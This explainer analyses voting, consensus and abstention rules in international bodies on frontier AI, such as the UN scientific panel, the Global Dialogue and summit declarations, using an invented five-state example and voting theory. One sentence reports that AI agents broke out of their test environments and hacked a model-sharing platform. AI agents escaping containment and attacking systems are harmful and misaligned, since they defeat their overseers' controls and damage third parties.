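# Abstention and opt-outs in consensus-based international bodies for frontier AI

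## What are consensus, abstention and opt-out?

Abstention and opt-outs let a state distance itself from a collective decision without stopping the other members of an international body from taking it. They matter most in bodies that decide by consensus, where a proposal passes only if no member formally objects, so a single objection can block it. Several governments now want common rules for the most powerful AI systems, but it is unsettled how a body making those rules would decide on them. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among its open questions.

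### Frontier AI and the states behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Diplomats often use the term without defining it. For example, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, refers to "frontier models" but never defines them. A developer state is one where companies build frontier AI, or one that controls something they need to build it, such as advanced chips. The United States meets both criteria. On 16 November 2026 its Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

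Some governments want common rules for frontier AI because its effects cross borders. A model released in one country can help someone mount a cyberattack in another, so strict testing at home gives limited protection if a neighbour's companies release untested models. The nine heads of state and government who signed the Paris Declaration, including those of France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, hold that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with misuse in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as the main concerns. Neither the United States nor China signed. Ten days later President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global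 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Even so, American and Chinese officials had discussed an emergency mechanism in September for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, though it was not yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

### Unanimity, consensus, supermajority, majority

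Under unanimity, every member must vote in favour. Under consensus, the chair asks whether there are objections and, if there are none, declares the matter decided without needing a vote. A majority rule requires more than half of the votes, and a supermajority rule requires a larger fixed share, most often two-thirds. The United Nations General Assembly, where each state has one vote, uses both kinds of majority. Its *Rules of Procedure* require two-thirds for "important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security and the admission of new members, and a simple majority for the rest.

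People often treat unanimity and consensus as the same because both give every member a veto, the power to stop a decision by objecting. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal note written in about twenty hours, sorts organisations into unanimity, supermajority, majority and weighted voting, with no separate category for consensus. Under unanimity, a hesitant state must support a proposal, while under consensus it need only refrain from blocking it. Ebo and Prizeman, two UN disarmament officials, stress in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026) that a state can join a consensus while holding serious concerns about the text. Japan did roughly this at the International Criminal Court's review conference in Kampala, where its delegate described Japan's problems with the amendments on aggression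 and then said that Japan would not block them. Letting a proposal pass without endorsing it is called standing aside.

A text can also pass with no votes against it and still lack consensus. In 2018, states reviewing the UN programme against illicit small arms voted 98 to 0 for their final document. Ebo and Prizeman do not count this as consensus in the strict sense, because two states had objected to the paragraphs on ammunition and the conference had put those paragraphs to a vote. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, there is no consensus if 192 member states agree on a text but one asks for a vote.

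In the bodies that run environmental treaties, the presiding officer judges from the sense of the meeting whether an objection exists, according to InforMEA, a UN information portal on those treaties. Only a formal objection can stop a decision, which InforMEA defines as a spoken or written statement informing the meeting that a delegation objects. Chairs have sometimes stretched their discretion. At the Cancún climate conference in 2010, the Mexican foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, overruled Bolivia's express objection and declared a consensus, to applause. The legal commentary *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* discusses this alongside the Arms Trade Treaty conference of March 2013, where Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. Mexico, with support from Japan, Nigeria and others, proposed adopting it anyway, arguing that the UN had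 no established definition of consensus. Russia protested, and the conference president ruled that one state could block adoption. Supporters took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3 with 23 abstentions.

Mexico was right that consensus has no general definition, but it overstated the vagueness. The first president of the conference that wrote the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention had called consensus "impossible of definition", yet the convention defines it as "the absence of any formal objection" for certain decisions of the council that oversees deep-sea mining. The strict reading also explains why negotiators so often insist on a fallback voting rule, which they would hardly need if a chair could ignore a few objectors. In practice, whether an objection blocks consensus may still depend on who makes it. Three smaller states had already objected at the arms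 conference, but its president did not announce that one state could block consensus until Russia had spoken. A chair who would overrule Bolivia would probably hesitate to overrule a developer state.

Some bodies combine consensus with a fallback to voting, though the fallback does not necessarily change how they behave. The review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must exhaust all efforts at consensus on a matter of substance, after which the president may defer the matter for 48 hours and then call a vote, which requires a two-thirds majority. According to Ebo and Prizeman, no review conference has ever adopted a decision that way, and several have ended without a substantive outcome rather than vote.

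Votes can also be unequal. The International Monetary Fund weights them largely by economic size and requires 85% of the total vote to change its members' quotas. The United States alone holds enough votes to block such a change. A state's share of the vote can therefore give it a veto even if no rule explicitly grants it one.

### Abstaining, opting out and never joining

A state abstains when a body holds a vote and the state votes neither for nor against. It opts out when it uses a right to be released from a rule that the body has adopted and that would otherwise bind it. A state can also stay outside the treaty or body altogether, which requires no right or procedure because a treaty binds only the states that accept it.

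Consensus, abstention and opt-out are easy to confuse at treaty conferences, because adopting a text and accepting it as law are separate steps. In 2017, 122 states voted for the text of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against, Singapore abstained, and the nuclear-weapon states did not take part in the negotiations. The vote did not bind any state, so Singapore's abstention did not exempt it from anything, and the 122 states in favour still had to join the treaty to be bound by it. Ebo and Prizeman point out that a state can even join a consensus on a treaty text and then never become a party. A treaty of this kind is an opt-in arrangement that binds only the states that expressly accept it. An opt-out matters only where a body can make rules that bind its members without getting each member's consent again.

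Many international texts are not binding, and states use "disassociation" from parts of them as a substitute for opting out. In July 2025 a UN working group on the security of information and communications technologies adopted its final report by consensus. The United States did not block the report but then announced its disassociation from four paragraphs, objecting among other things to references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals. By disassociating, a state signals that it does not consider itself bound by any commitments in the passages it names. Ebo and Prizeman see a risk that states will start to pick and choose among the parts of an agreement. Disassociation also hurts the other members, because negotiators are less likely to reuse those passages later as agreed language.

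Unlike a state that never joined, a state that abstains or opts out keeps its seat and its vote on the next rule. A non-member may still have influence from outside if the members need its cooperation.

### Four effects of an abstention

The legal effect of an abstention depends entirely on the rules of the body. It can have any of four.

**An abstention can block a decision** when the rules require a fixed number of votes in favour. Under strict unanimity, a single abstention is enough. Abstentions can also block a decision when the threshold is a share of the whole membership. If a body of ten needs seven votes in favour, a proposal with six votes in favour and four abstentions fails, just as it would if the four had voted no.

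**An abstention may be left out of the count.** The General Assembly's two-thirds majority is two-thirds of the members "present and voting", and its rule 86 treats members that abstain as not voting. If 100 states vote for a proposal, 45 vote against and 40 abstain, the proposal passes with 69% of the 145 votes cast. It would fail if the two-thirds were measured against all 185 states in the room, because 100 is only 54% of them. To prevent a small group of voters from deciding, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rules also require the two-thirds to include a majority of all the states taking part. With 80 votes for, 30 against and 75 abstentions, a proposal would have 73% of the votes cast but still fail, because 80 is less than half of 185. Enough abstentions can therefore block a decision under these rules, even though they are left out of the two-thirds count.

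An abstention can let a decision pass and still bind the abstainer. In this case, the member could have blocked the decision but chose not to. Standing aside under consensus has this effect when the body's decisions are binding, and so does an abstention by a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The abstainer puts its doubts on record but must comply like everyone else. An outvoted member of a majority-voting body is also bound, but it had no power to veto the decision.

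**Abstention can let a decision pass while exempting the abstainer from applying it.** The European Union's constructive abstention and a rule of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, both work this way. Such an abstention has much the same effect as an opt-out, except that the state claims its exemption when the decision is made, and the others know before the text becomes final who will be outside it.

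A government that announces that it "abstained" on an AI rule may thus have killed it, ignored it, accepted it or escaped it.

### An invented example: five states and a common test

In this invented case, five states belong to a body that can make binding rules. Arland and Estmark are developer states, home to companies that build frontier models. Belmar, Corvia and Delvia have no such companies. Under a proposed rule, no member may let a company release a frontier model from its territory until the model has gone through a common test for dangerous capabilities. Every member bound by the rule would pay a share of the cost of the testing centre.

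Arland, Belmar and Corvia favour the proposal. Delvia is lukewarm, mainly because of the bill, and abstains whenever it can. Estmark is opposed because the test would delay its companies' releases.

| Rule | Result | States the test binds | Developer states among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | Fails: Delvia and Estmark do not vote in favour | None | None |
| Consensus | Fails: Estmark objects | None | None |
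| Consensus with exempting abstention | Passes if Estmark abstains, fails if it objects | Arland, Belmar, Corvia | Arland |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | Passes, 3 to 1 | All five | Arland, Estmark |
| Majority with an opt-out | Passes, 3 to 1; Estmark then opts out | Arland, Belmar, Corvia, Delvia | Arland |

The rule fails under both unanimity and consensus, but for different reasons. Under unanimity, an abstention is enough to block it, so the supporters would have to win over both Delvia and Estmark. Under consensus, Delvia's doubts don't block the rule, so the supporters need only persuade Estmark not to object. The rule would then bind all five states.

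An exempting abstention helps only if an exemption would satisfy the opponent. If Estmark wants only to spare its own companies the delay, it can abstain, and the supporters get their test. But if Estmark fears that customers abroad will come to expect the test and avoid models that have not taken it, an exemption is of little use, and Estmark will object and stop the test for everyone.

The two-thirds rule is the only one of the five that binds both developer states, and it does so because Delvia abstains. Three of the four votes cast are in favour, which is 75%. If the rule required two-thirds of all members, or if Delvia voted no, the same three votes would be 60% and the test would be rejected. The outcome therefore depends on Delvia, the state that cares least about the test.

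Under a majority rule with an opt-out, Estmark cannot stop the others and can only exempt itself. The rule also binds Delvia by default, and a lukewarm state may well not bother to leave. Under the exempting abstention, the same indifference puts Delvia outside the rule. Whether Delvia is bound probably makes little difference to the test, since it has no frontier companies, though the testing centre would not receive Delvia's money if Delvia were outside. Either way, the test covers the companies of only one of the two developer states.

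The two-thirds result also depends on Estmark being a member of the body. Forethought lists the difficulty of getting likely losers to join as one weakness of majority voting, and a developer state that expects to lose votes on its own industry has good reason to stay out. Without Estmark, the proposal would pass by three votes to none, with Delvia abstaining, and would bind the same four states as the majority rule with an opt-out. Estmark's companies would go untested either way, but as a non-member Estmark would also have no vote on what the test contains.

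## How do today's international AI bodies decide, and what happens when a state refuses?

None of the international bodies set up for AI can impose a rule on a state that rejects it. The United Nations has a scientific panel, which writes reports, and a yearly forum, where governments talk. Outside the UN, several governments cooperate through a network of testing institutes, 29 states have signed up to an organisation that China proposed, and the United States and China are setting up a bilateral channel. The Council of Europe's AI convention is legally binding, but only on the states that join it. A government that dislikes what one of these bodies is doing therefore rarely needs a veto, because it can vote no, decline to sign or stay away. The others can carry on without it, though they may achieve little if the absent state is the United States or China.

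### The panel that the United States voted against

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments. Each year they must summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and they can add shorter briefs on subjects of their choosing. They may inform policy but not prescribe it. Their mandate excludes military AI. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons run by consensus.

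The Assembly adopted the AI resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote, although any delegation could have asked for one. The United States did not ask, though it cast the only vote against another text that morning. That text, on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, passed by 114 to 1 with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

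Within six months the United States had hardened its position. When the Secretary-General's list of 40 names came before the Assembly for approval on 12 February 2026, the American representative asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members cast no vote. AP reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

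The American delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and wanted the UN to stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, added that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She complained that the selection of members lacked transparency. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, said he had chosen the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies.

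Lovelace's point about authority doesn't fit the Panel well, because the Panel has no authority. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel rules out any role in setting rules or enforcing standards. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what such bodies might become.

Ukraine abstained for a narrower reason. It supported the Panel and had joined the European Union's statement welcoming it, but it objected to one of the 40 people on the list, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative accused him of close links to Russian state institutions. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject him and accept the rest. By abstaining, it recorded its objection without opposing the Panel.

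The American vote did not change the outcome either. Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel regardless of their government's view of it. Tony Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main job is at a large US technology company. (Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.)

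No government can block or delay the Panel's publications, because its findings need no UN review or approval. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that, as the General Assembly opened in September 2026, the Panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The United States had no formal way to stop the Panel from reporting on an American company's failure. But the Panel only synthesises existing research. It has no right to inspect a company or demand its test results, so it depends on what firms and outside investigators choose to publish.

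A hostile government can still cause problems for the Panel's funding and future. The Assembly gave the Panel no new budget and told the UN secretariat to support it within existing resources, topped up by voluntary contributions. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) lists the funders so far as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on technology-sector wealth. The Assembly may also reconsider the terms of both the Panel and the Dialogue at its session beginning in 2027, where the United States, like every other member, will have one vote.

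### What the panel does with dissent

Resolution 79/325 contains no rule for what the Panel's 40 experts should do when they disagree. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and adopted a vague text because it was politically easier. Developing countries had wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. This left the Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to write the procedures.

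On the day the experts were appointed, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish what they agreed. In March 2026, Guterres gave them "a few months" to establish working methods, form working groups and deliver an assessment (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

The Panel's preliminary report came out in July with the caveat that "no member endorses every point". Much like members who stand aside under consensus, each expert lets the whole report through without vouching for all of it. The caveat does not show which points were contested, or by how many of the 40 members. Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden object that the Panel has smoothed over disagreement it is supposed to document. They want it to publish its threshold for consensus and explain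 how it treats minority positions. One of these critics, Virginia Dignum, supported the idea of the Panel and sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

Other scientific bodies have settled this in different ways. Under the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, which governed an earlier international report, the chair seeks consensus among an expert advisory panel and makes the decision if its members still disagree. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chaired that report, now co-chairs the UN Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, so he has already worked under one rule the Panel could use.

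The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments far more power, because they approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Oweke observes that these approvals have become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised. But a government can hardly disown a summary it has approved in this way, whereas Washington can easily dismiss a UN report on AI that it had no part in. Oweke warns that policymakers may ignore a panel that is completely cut off from them.

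Government approval is probably the bigger risk for frontier AI. Much of the evidence concerns a few companies in the United States and China, and line-by-line approval would let each government negotiate every sentence about its own firms.

### A dialogue with nothing to block

A state has almost nothing to refuse in the Global Dialogue. Governments meet companies, academics and civil society groups for up to two days a year, and two co-chairs then draft a summary. No state has to endorse the summary, so none can block it. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026.

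According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, earlier drafts of the resolution were more ambitious. The June 2025 draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, but this proved contentious, and by July it had become a declaration that governments would negotiate. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will only hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024.

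Any state that objected to a formal UN text on AI had thus got its way before the Assembly met, so it had less reason to ask for a vote. After the adoption, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN remained relevant. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, warned other delegations not to mistake the group's flexibility for a retreat from its priorities.

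Observers disagree about how much was lost. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, praise the resolution's detail, which they contrast with the vague commitments that states often accept for the sake of consensus. Oweke, as noted, calls the same text vague. Both descriptions are fair, because the resolution is precise about membership, dates and reporting but has no provision on how the Panel should reach its conclusions.

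A single state could have more influence over the 2027 consultations, which are meant to get governments to agree. The Assembly did not specify what happens if they don't, so a government could hold out much as it would under consensus. The text's supporters could then take it to the Assembly and win a vote, as the backers of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013.

### A Russian draft divides the UN

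In November 2026 Russia submitted a draft resolution about the Panel and the Dialogue to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and is open to all UN members. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays the UN's press release. Russian media reports, including Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), give 42 abstentions. The difference does not affect the result, because abstentions do not count towards the majority. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

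According to UN figures, the draft won 58% of the votes cast, but only 43% of the 183 participating states supported it. It would have failed under the two-thirds rule the Assembly uses for important questions.

Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and Brazil, China and India voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). It affirms the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI, calls for wider access to the technology for developing countries and opposes letting a few companies and states monopolise it. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said the draft appealed to countries that wanted to build their digital future without being dictated to. He accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay important decisions, especially on technology sharing.

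The Western delegations described their objections differently. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process, probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, before substantive discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

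Mexico voted in favour of the draft but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Abstaining was a sensible choice because Zambia's complaint was about funding, not the draft's aims.

Several governments that opposed the draft had welcomed the Panel in February, including Canada, Norway, Switzerland and the members of the European Union. A vote against a text about the Panel is therefore poor evidence of what a government thinks of the Panel itself. Voting was also fairly routine in the committee, which approved 12 of its 13 texts by vote. Still, Britain had some grounds for saying that the vote showed a lack of consensus. The Assembly had created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote fifteen months earlier,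 and 57 states were now opposing a text presented as supporting them.

### Bodies that a state must choose to join

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science grew out of the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models, which the United States and Britain set up around the first AI summits. Mishra and Manger also list Japan, France, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Kenya and the European Union as members, but not China. The network exists for technical cooperation and cannot bind its members, so an institute that dislikes a joint project can decline to join while the others go ahead. A refusal by the American or British institute would matter most, because the others would lose a partner with access to leading companies.

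The World AI Cooperation Organization is meant to be a full intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China proposed it in 2025, and no country formally announced its membership for a year. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian states. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, signed for Beijing, and Guterres attended the ceremony, as Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*.

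The organisation will have no authority over states outside the agreement, although its name suggests a universal body. Signing alone usually does not make a state a member, because most treaties of this kind also require ratification. Governments that distrust the project can ignore it without voting against anything. A dissenting member's options will depend on the agreement's terms for voting and withdrawal, and on how much China, as host and initiator, wants to avoid open disagreement.

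The United States and China have gone furthest in excluding other states. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

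The dialogue has only two members, so any decision needs both, and abstaining has the same effect as refusing. Either government can stop the arrangement by not answering a message. Unlike in the UN bodies, though, the two leading developer states have both chosen to take part. The Center on International Cooperation calls their deal narrow, which may be why they could reach it. The two governments can tell each other about serious incidents without restricting their companies or accepting a third party's judgement.

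### Refusing by not signing

Summit declarations are open for signature and bind no one, so a government can refuse by not signing. The United States and Britain did this at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. A year later, at a summit in Spain on military AI, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a pledge on how armed forces should use the technology. The United States and China were among the 50 that did not, according to a Reuters report carried by Asia Financial.

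The pledge required little. Its 20 principles included affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and keeping clear chains of command, and signatories had to share information about national oversight only where consistent with national security. At two earlier summits, in 2023 and 2024, around 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had endorsed a more modest blueprint.

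The drop may have happened because the text had become more concrete. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more specific policies, even non-binding ones. Several attendees and delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign any joint agreement. Both factors were present in Spain, and the numbers don't show how much each contributed.

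Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma because governments want responsible limits but don't want to be the only ones observing them. If he is right, each refusal by a major military power gives the others another reason to refuse, so a missing signature does more harm here than in a field where each country benefits from its own restraint.

The nine leaders behind the Paris Declaration of November 2026 committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, whereas the UN's 193 members had been unable to agree even to negotiate a declaration of common understandings. A small group can write a more specific text because it does not need the consent of states that would object. But the framework will have to work without the governments of the two countries with the most advanced AI industries.

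### The reasons that governments give

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that the subject falls within the Council's remit because AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The American side also opposed shifting responsibility onto international organisations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead.

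The American position is consistent. A government that fears a drift towards global governance will object to the first step, which explains the vote against a panel with no regulatory power. The position is also compatible with the incident channel with China, because no international organisation runs it.

China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety at the same meeting. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major powers", presumably the United States, of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony. In February China had asked the Panel to treat capacity-building for developing countries as a core issue. Its support for international rules is harder to assess than American opposition to them, because the UN texts it voted for do not oblige it to test or restrict any Chinese model, and it signed neither the military pledge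 nor the Paris Declaration.

Russia presents its draft as a defence of developing countries against a few dominant states and companies. It aims to spread the technology more widely, and Russia has shown less interest in restraining it. The draft expressly excludes military AI, and Russia's ambassador to the UN has said he sees no reason for additional limits on such systems.

The European Union supports the Panel and puts most weight on the Panel's scientific independence and on keeping the Dialogue open to participants other than governments. When it opposed Russia's draft, it was defending a process it had helped negotiate. Its refusal is the easiest of the four to reverse, because the EU might well accept a similar text from the 2027 consultations.

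No body in the table below can bind the United States or China against its will. Only the Security Council could bind states that had not agreed to its decision, because its binding resolutions apply to every UN member, but both countries can veto those resolutions as permanent members. Either could let a resolution pass by abstaining, though an American abstention looks very unlikely after Kratsios's speech. The Council has so far only held briefings on frontier AI.

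| Body or text | Members | Powers | How it decides | What a refusing state can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Publishes reports and briefs | The experts set their own procedures | Criticise the findings or withhold money |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies, academics and civil society | Discussion only | The co-chairs draft a summary | Stay away, or hold out in the 2027 consultations |
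| UN General Assembly, on AI texts | 193 states | Creates UN bodies and makes recommendations | Without a vote, or by majority if a member asks for a vote | Ask for a vote, then vote no or abstain |
| Testing institutes' network | National institutes and the EU | Technical cooperation | Members cooperate voluntarily | Stay out of a joint project |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories in July 2026 | Promotes cooperation and global governance | Depends on the founding agreement | Decline to join |
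| US–China dialogue | Two states | Talks and a planned incident channel | Both must agree | Stop it alone |
| Summit declarations | Whichever states sign | No legal force | Each state decides for itself | Leave its name off |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Can bind all UN members | Nine votes in favour and no veto | Veto, if it is a permanent member |

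## Why do states keep consensus rules, and what do these cost?

States keep consensus rules because a veto lets them block decisions they oppose, and because nobody could enforce a majority decision on the states that voted against it. In return they accept slow bargaining, weaker texts and sometimes no decision. In November 2026 the 128 parties to a weapons convention met in Geneva to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. A majority wanted to negotiate, but Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and the others dropped it on the last night.

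### The case for a veto

Early international organisations decided by unanimity, because governments believed that imposing a decision on a state violated its sovereignty. According to Forethought, the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which ran matters such as post and telegraphs, began to use majority voting. Unanimity was impractical for them, and their remit was narrow enough for states to give up the veto. Their staff were also technical experts, who accepted majority decisions more readily than diplomats did.

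Governments have been much less willing to give up the veto over money and security. NATO decides by unanimity, and so does the Council of the European Union on tax and security. In frontier AI, agreeing on a common method for measuring what a model can do resembles the work of a technical union. But a rule on which models a company may release affects a developer state's economy and military strength, so its government will probably want a veto like the one NATO members have.

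That protection matters most to a state that would bear burdens the other voters do not share. In the General Assembly the United States has one vote out of 193, the same as a country with no AI industry, so a majority could vote for limits on American companies with little harm to its own members. Defenders of consensus argue that such a state, like Estmark in the invented example, will stay out of a body unless it can block such decisions. Forethought gives the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining, as an example. Its members would not agree to weighted voting, and the United States never joined. Forethought draws this connection tentatively, and the United States had other objections to the seabed regime.

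Defenders also argue that a government has less reason to break a rule it accepted than one it voted against. No court or police force can make the United States or China carry out a decision, and an outvoted government may ignore the rule or leave the body. If the most important members ignore its rules, the others have little reason to keep them.

### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

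The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned the argument about protection into a calculation in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule people would choose before they knew which side of future votes they would be on. Every rule involves two costs. One is the harm a member can expect from decisions made against its will, which falls as more votes are required and reaches zero under unanimity. The other is the time and effort members spend reaching agreement, which rises as more votes are required. The best rule has the lowest total cost.

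The table applies this to an invented body of ten states and shows the expected costs to a typical member for each proposal, in arbitrary units.

| Votes needed | Cost of losing votes | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if losing costs five times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 210 |
| 7 | 26 | 14 | 40 | 144 |
| 8 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 95 |
| 9 | 7 | 30 | 37 | 65 |
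| 10 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

On ordinary questions, requiring eight votes is the best rule, with a total cost of 35. The cost of agreement doubles between nine votes and ten because, when all ten are needed, any member can hold out for a concession unrelated to the proposal. With nine, the others can proceed without a state that asks too much.

The last column shows why the same ten states might still want unanimity for some questions. If losing a vote does five times as much harm, the protection is worth the extra bargaining, and the best rule is ten votes out of ten. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected groups to use different rules for different kinds of decision. An AI body might require eight votes to set the format of an incident report and ten to limit the training of new models.

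Consensus should be somewhat easier to reach than the last row suggests, because supporters need only persuade a hesitant state not to object. But the holdout problem remains, since one determined state can still block a decision until it gets the concessions it wants.

The calculation is harder when the members are unequal. In a real AI body, a developer state might lose five or fifty times as much as the other members from a limit on training. It would then want unanimity, while the rest would want eight votes. If the limit is pointless without the developer state, the others will probably have to accept unanimity.

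### Which organisations choose unanimity

The law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes applied this trade-off to states in 2014. According to Forethought's summary, they predict that groups of similar states will require fewer votes to make a decision, because similar states have less to fear from one another. They also predict less demanding voting rules among states that put more weight on the future, and they expect richer states to do so. A group of only rich countries should therefore have less demanding rules than a mixed one.

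The evidence supports some of this. Blake and Payton, two political scientists, studied about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 and found that smaller organisations and those dealing with security were more likely to use unanimity. Both findings fit the table, since bargaining is easier among a few members and losing a vote on security is damaging. How democratic the founding members were made no significant difference. Majority voting is more common than unanimity. Forethought estimates that after the Second World War about 45% of organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes.

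The prediction about rich countries fits less well. NATO and the OECD consist mostly of rich states, and both decide by unanimity. Security may explain NATO's rule, but not the OECD's.

For frontier AI, the theory points towards strict decision rules, because states are very unequal, with much of the industry in the United States and China, and the subject is closely tied to security. Unanimity would be easier to manage in a body with a few members than in one with 193, though those few would still include both countries.

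### When nobody can enforce the result

Buchanan and Tullock assumed that the losers of a vote obey, which courts and police can usually ensure among citizens. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006), Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli instead assume that each state complies with a decision only if doing so is in its own interest. Van Elteren and Kleshnina summarise the result in *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), writing that unanimity may be the only rule that members will respect.

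As a simplified example, suppose a body decides by majority, and membership is worth 1 a year more to a state than a world without cooperation. This year the state loses a vote, and carrying out the decision would leave it 5 worse off. If it refuses, the others permanently stop cooperating. The state should comply only if future years of cooperation are worth more to it than 5 today.

Whether a state complies depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value it puts today on a benefit of 1 next year. A benefit of 1 every year from next year on is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ / (1 − δ). The state complies if δ is 0.9, which makes these benefits worth 9, but breaks the rule if δ is 0.8, which makes them worth only 4. The switch comes at a δ of five-sixths, or about 0.83, where the benefits are worth 5.

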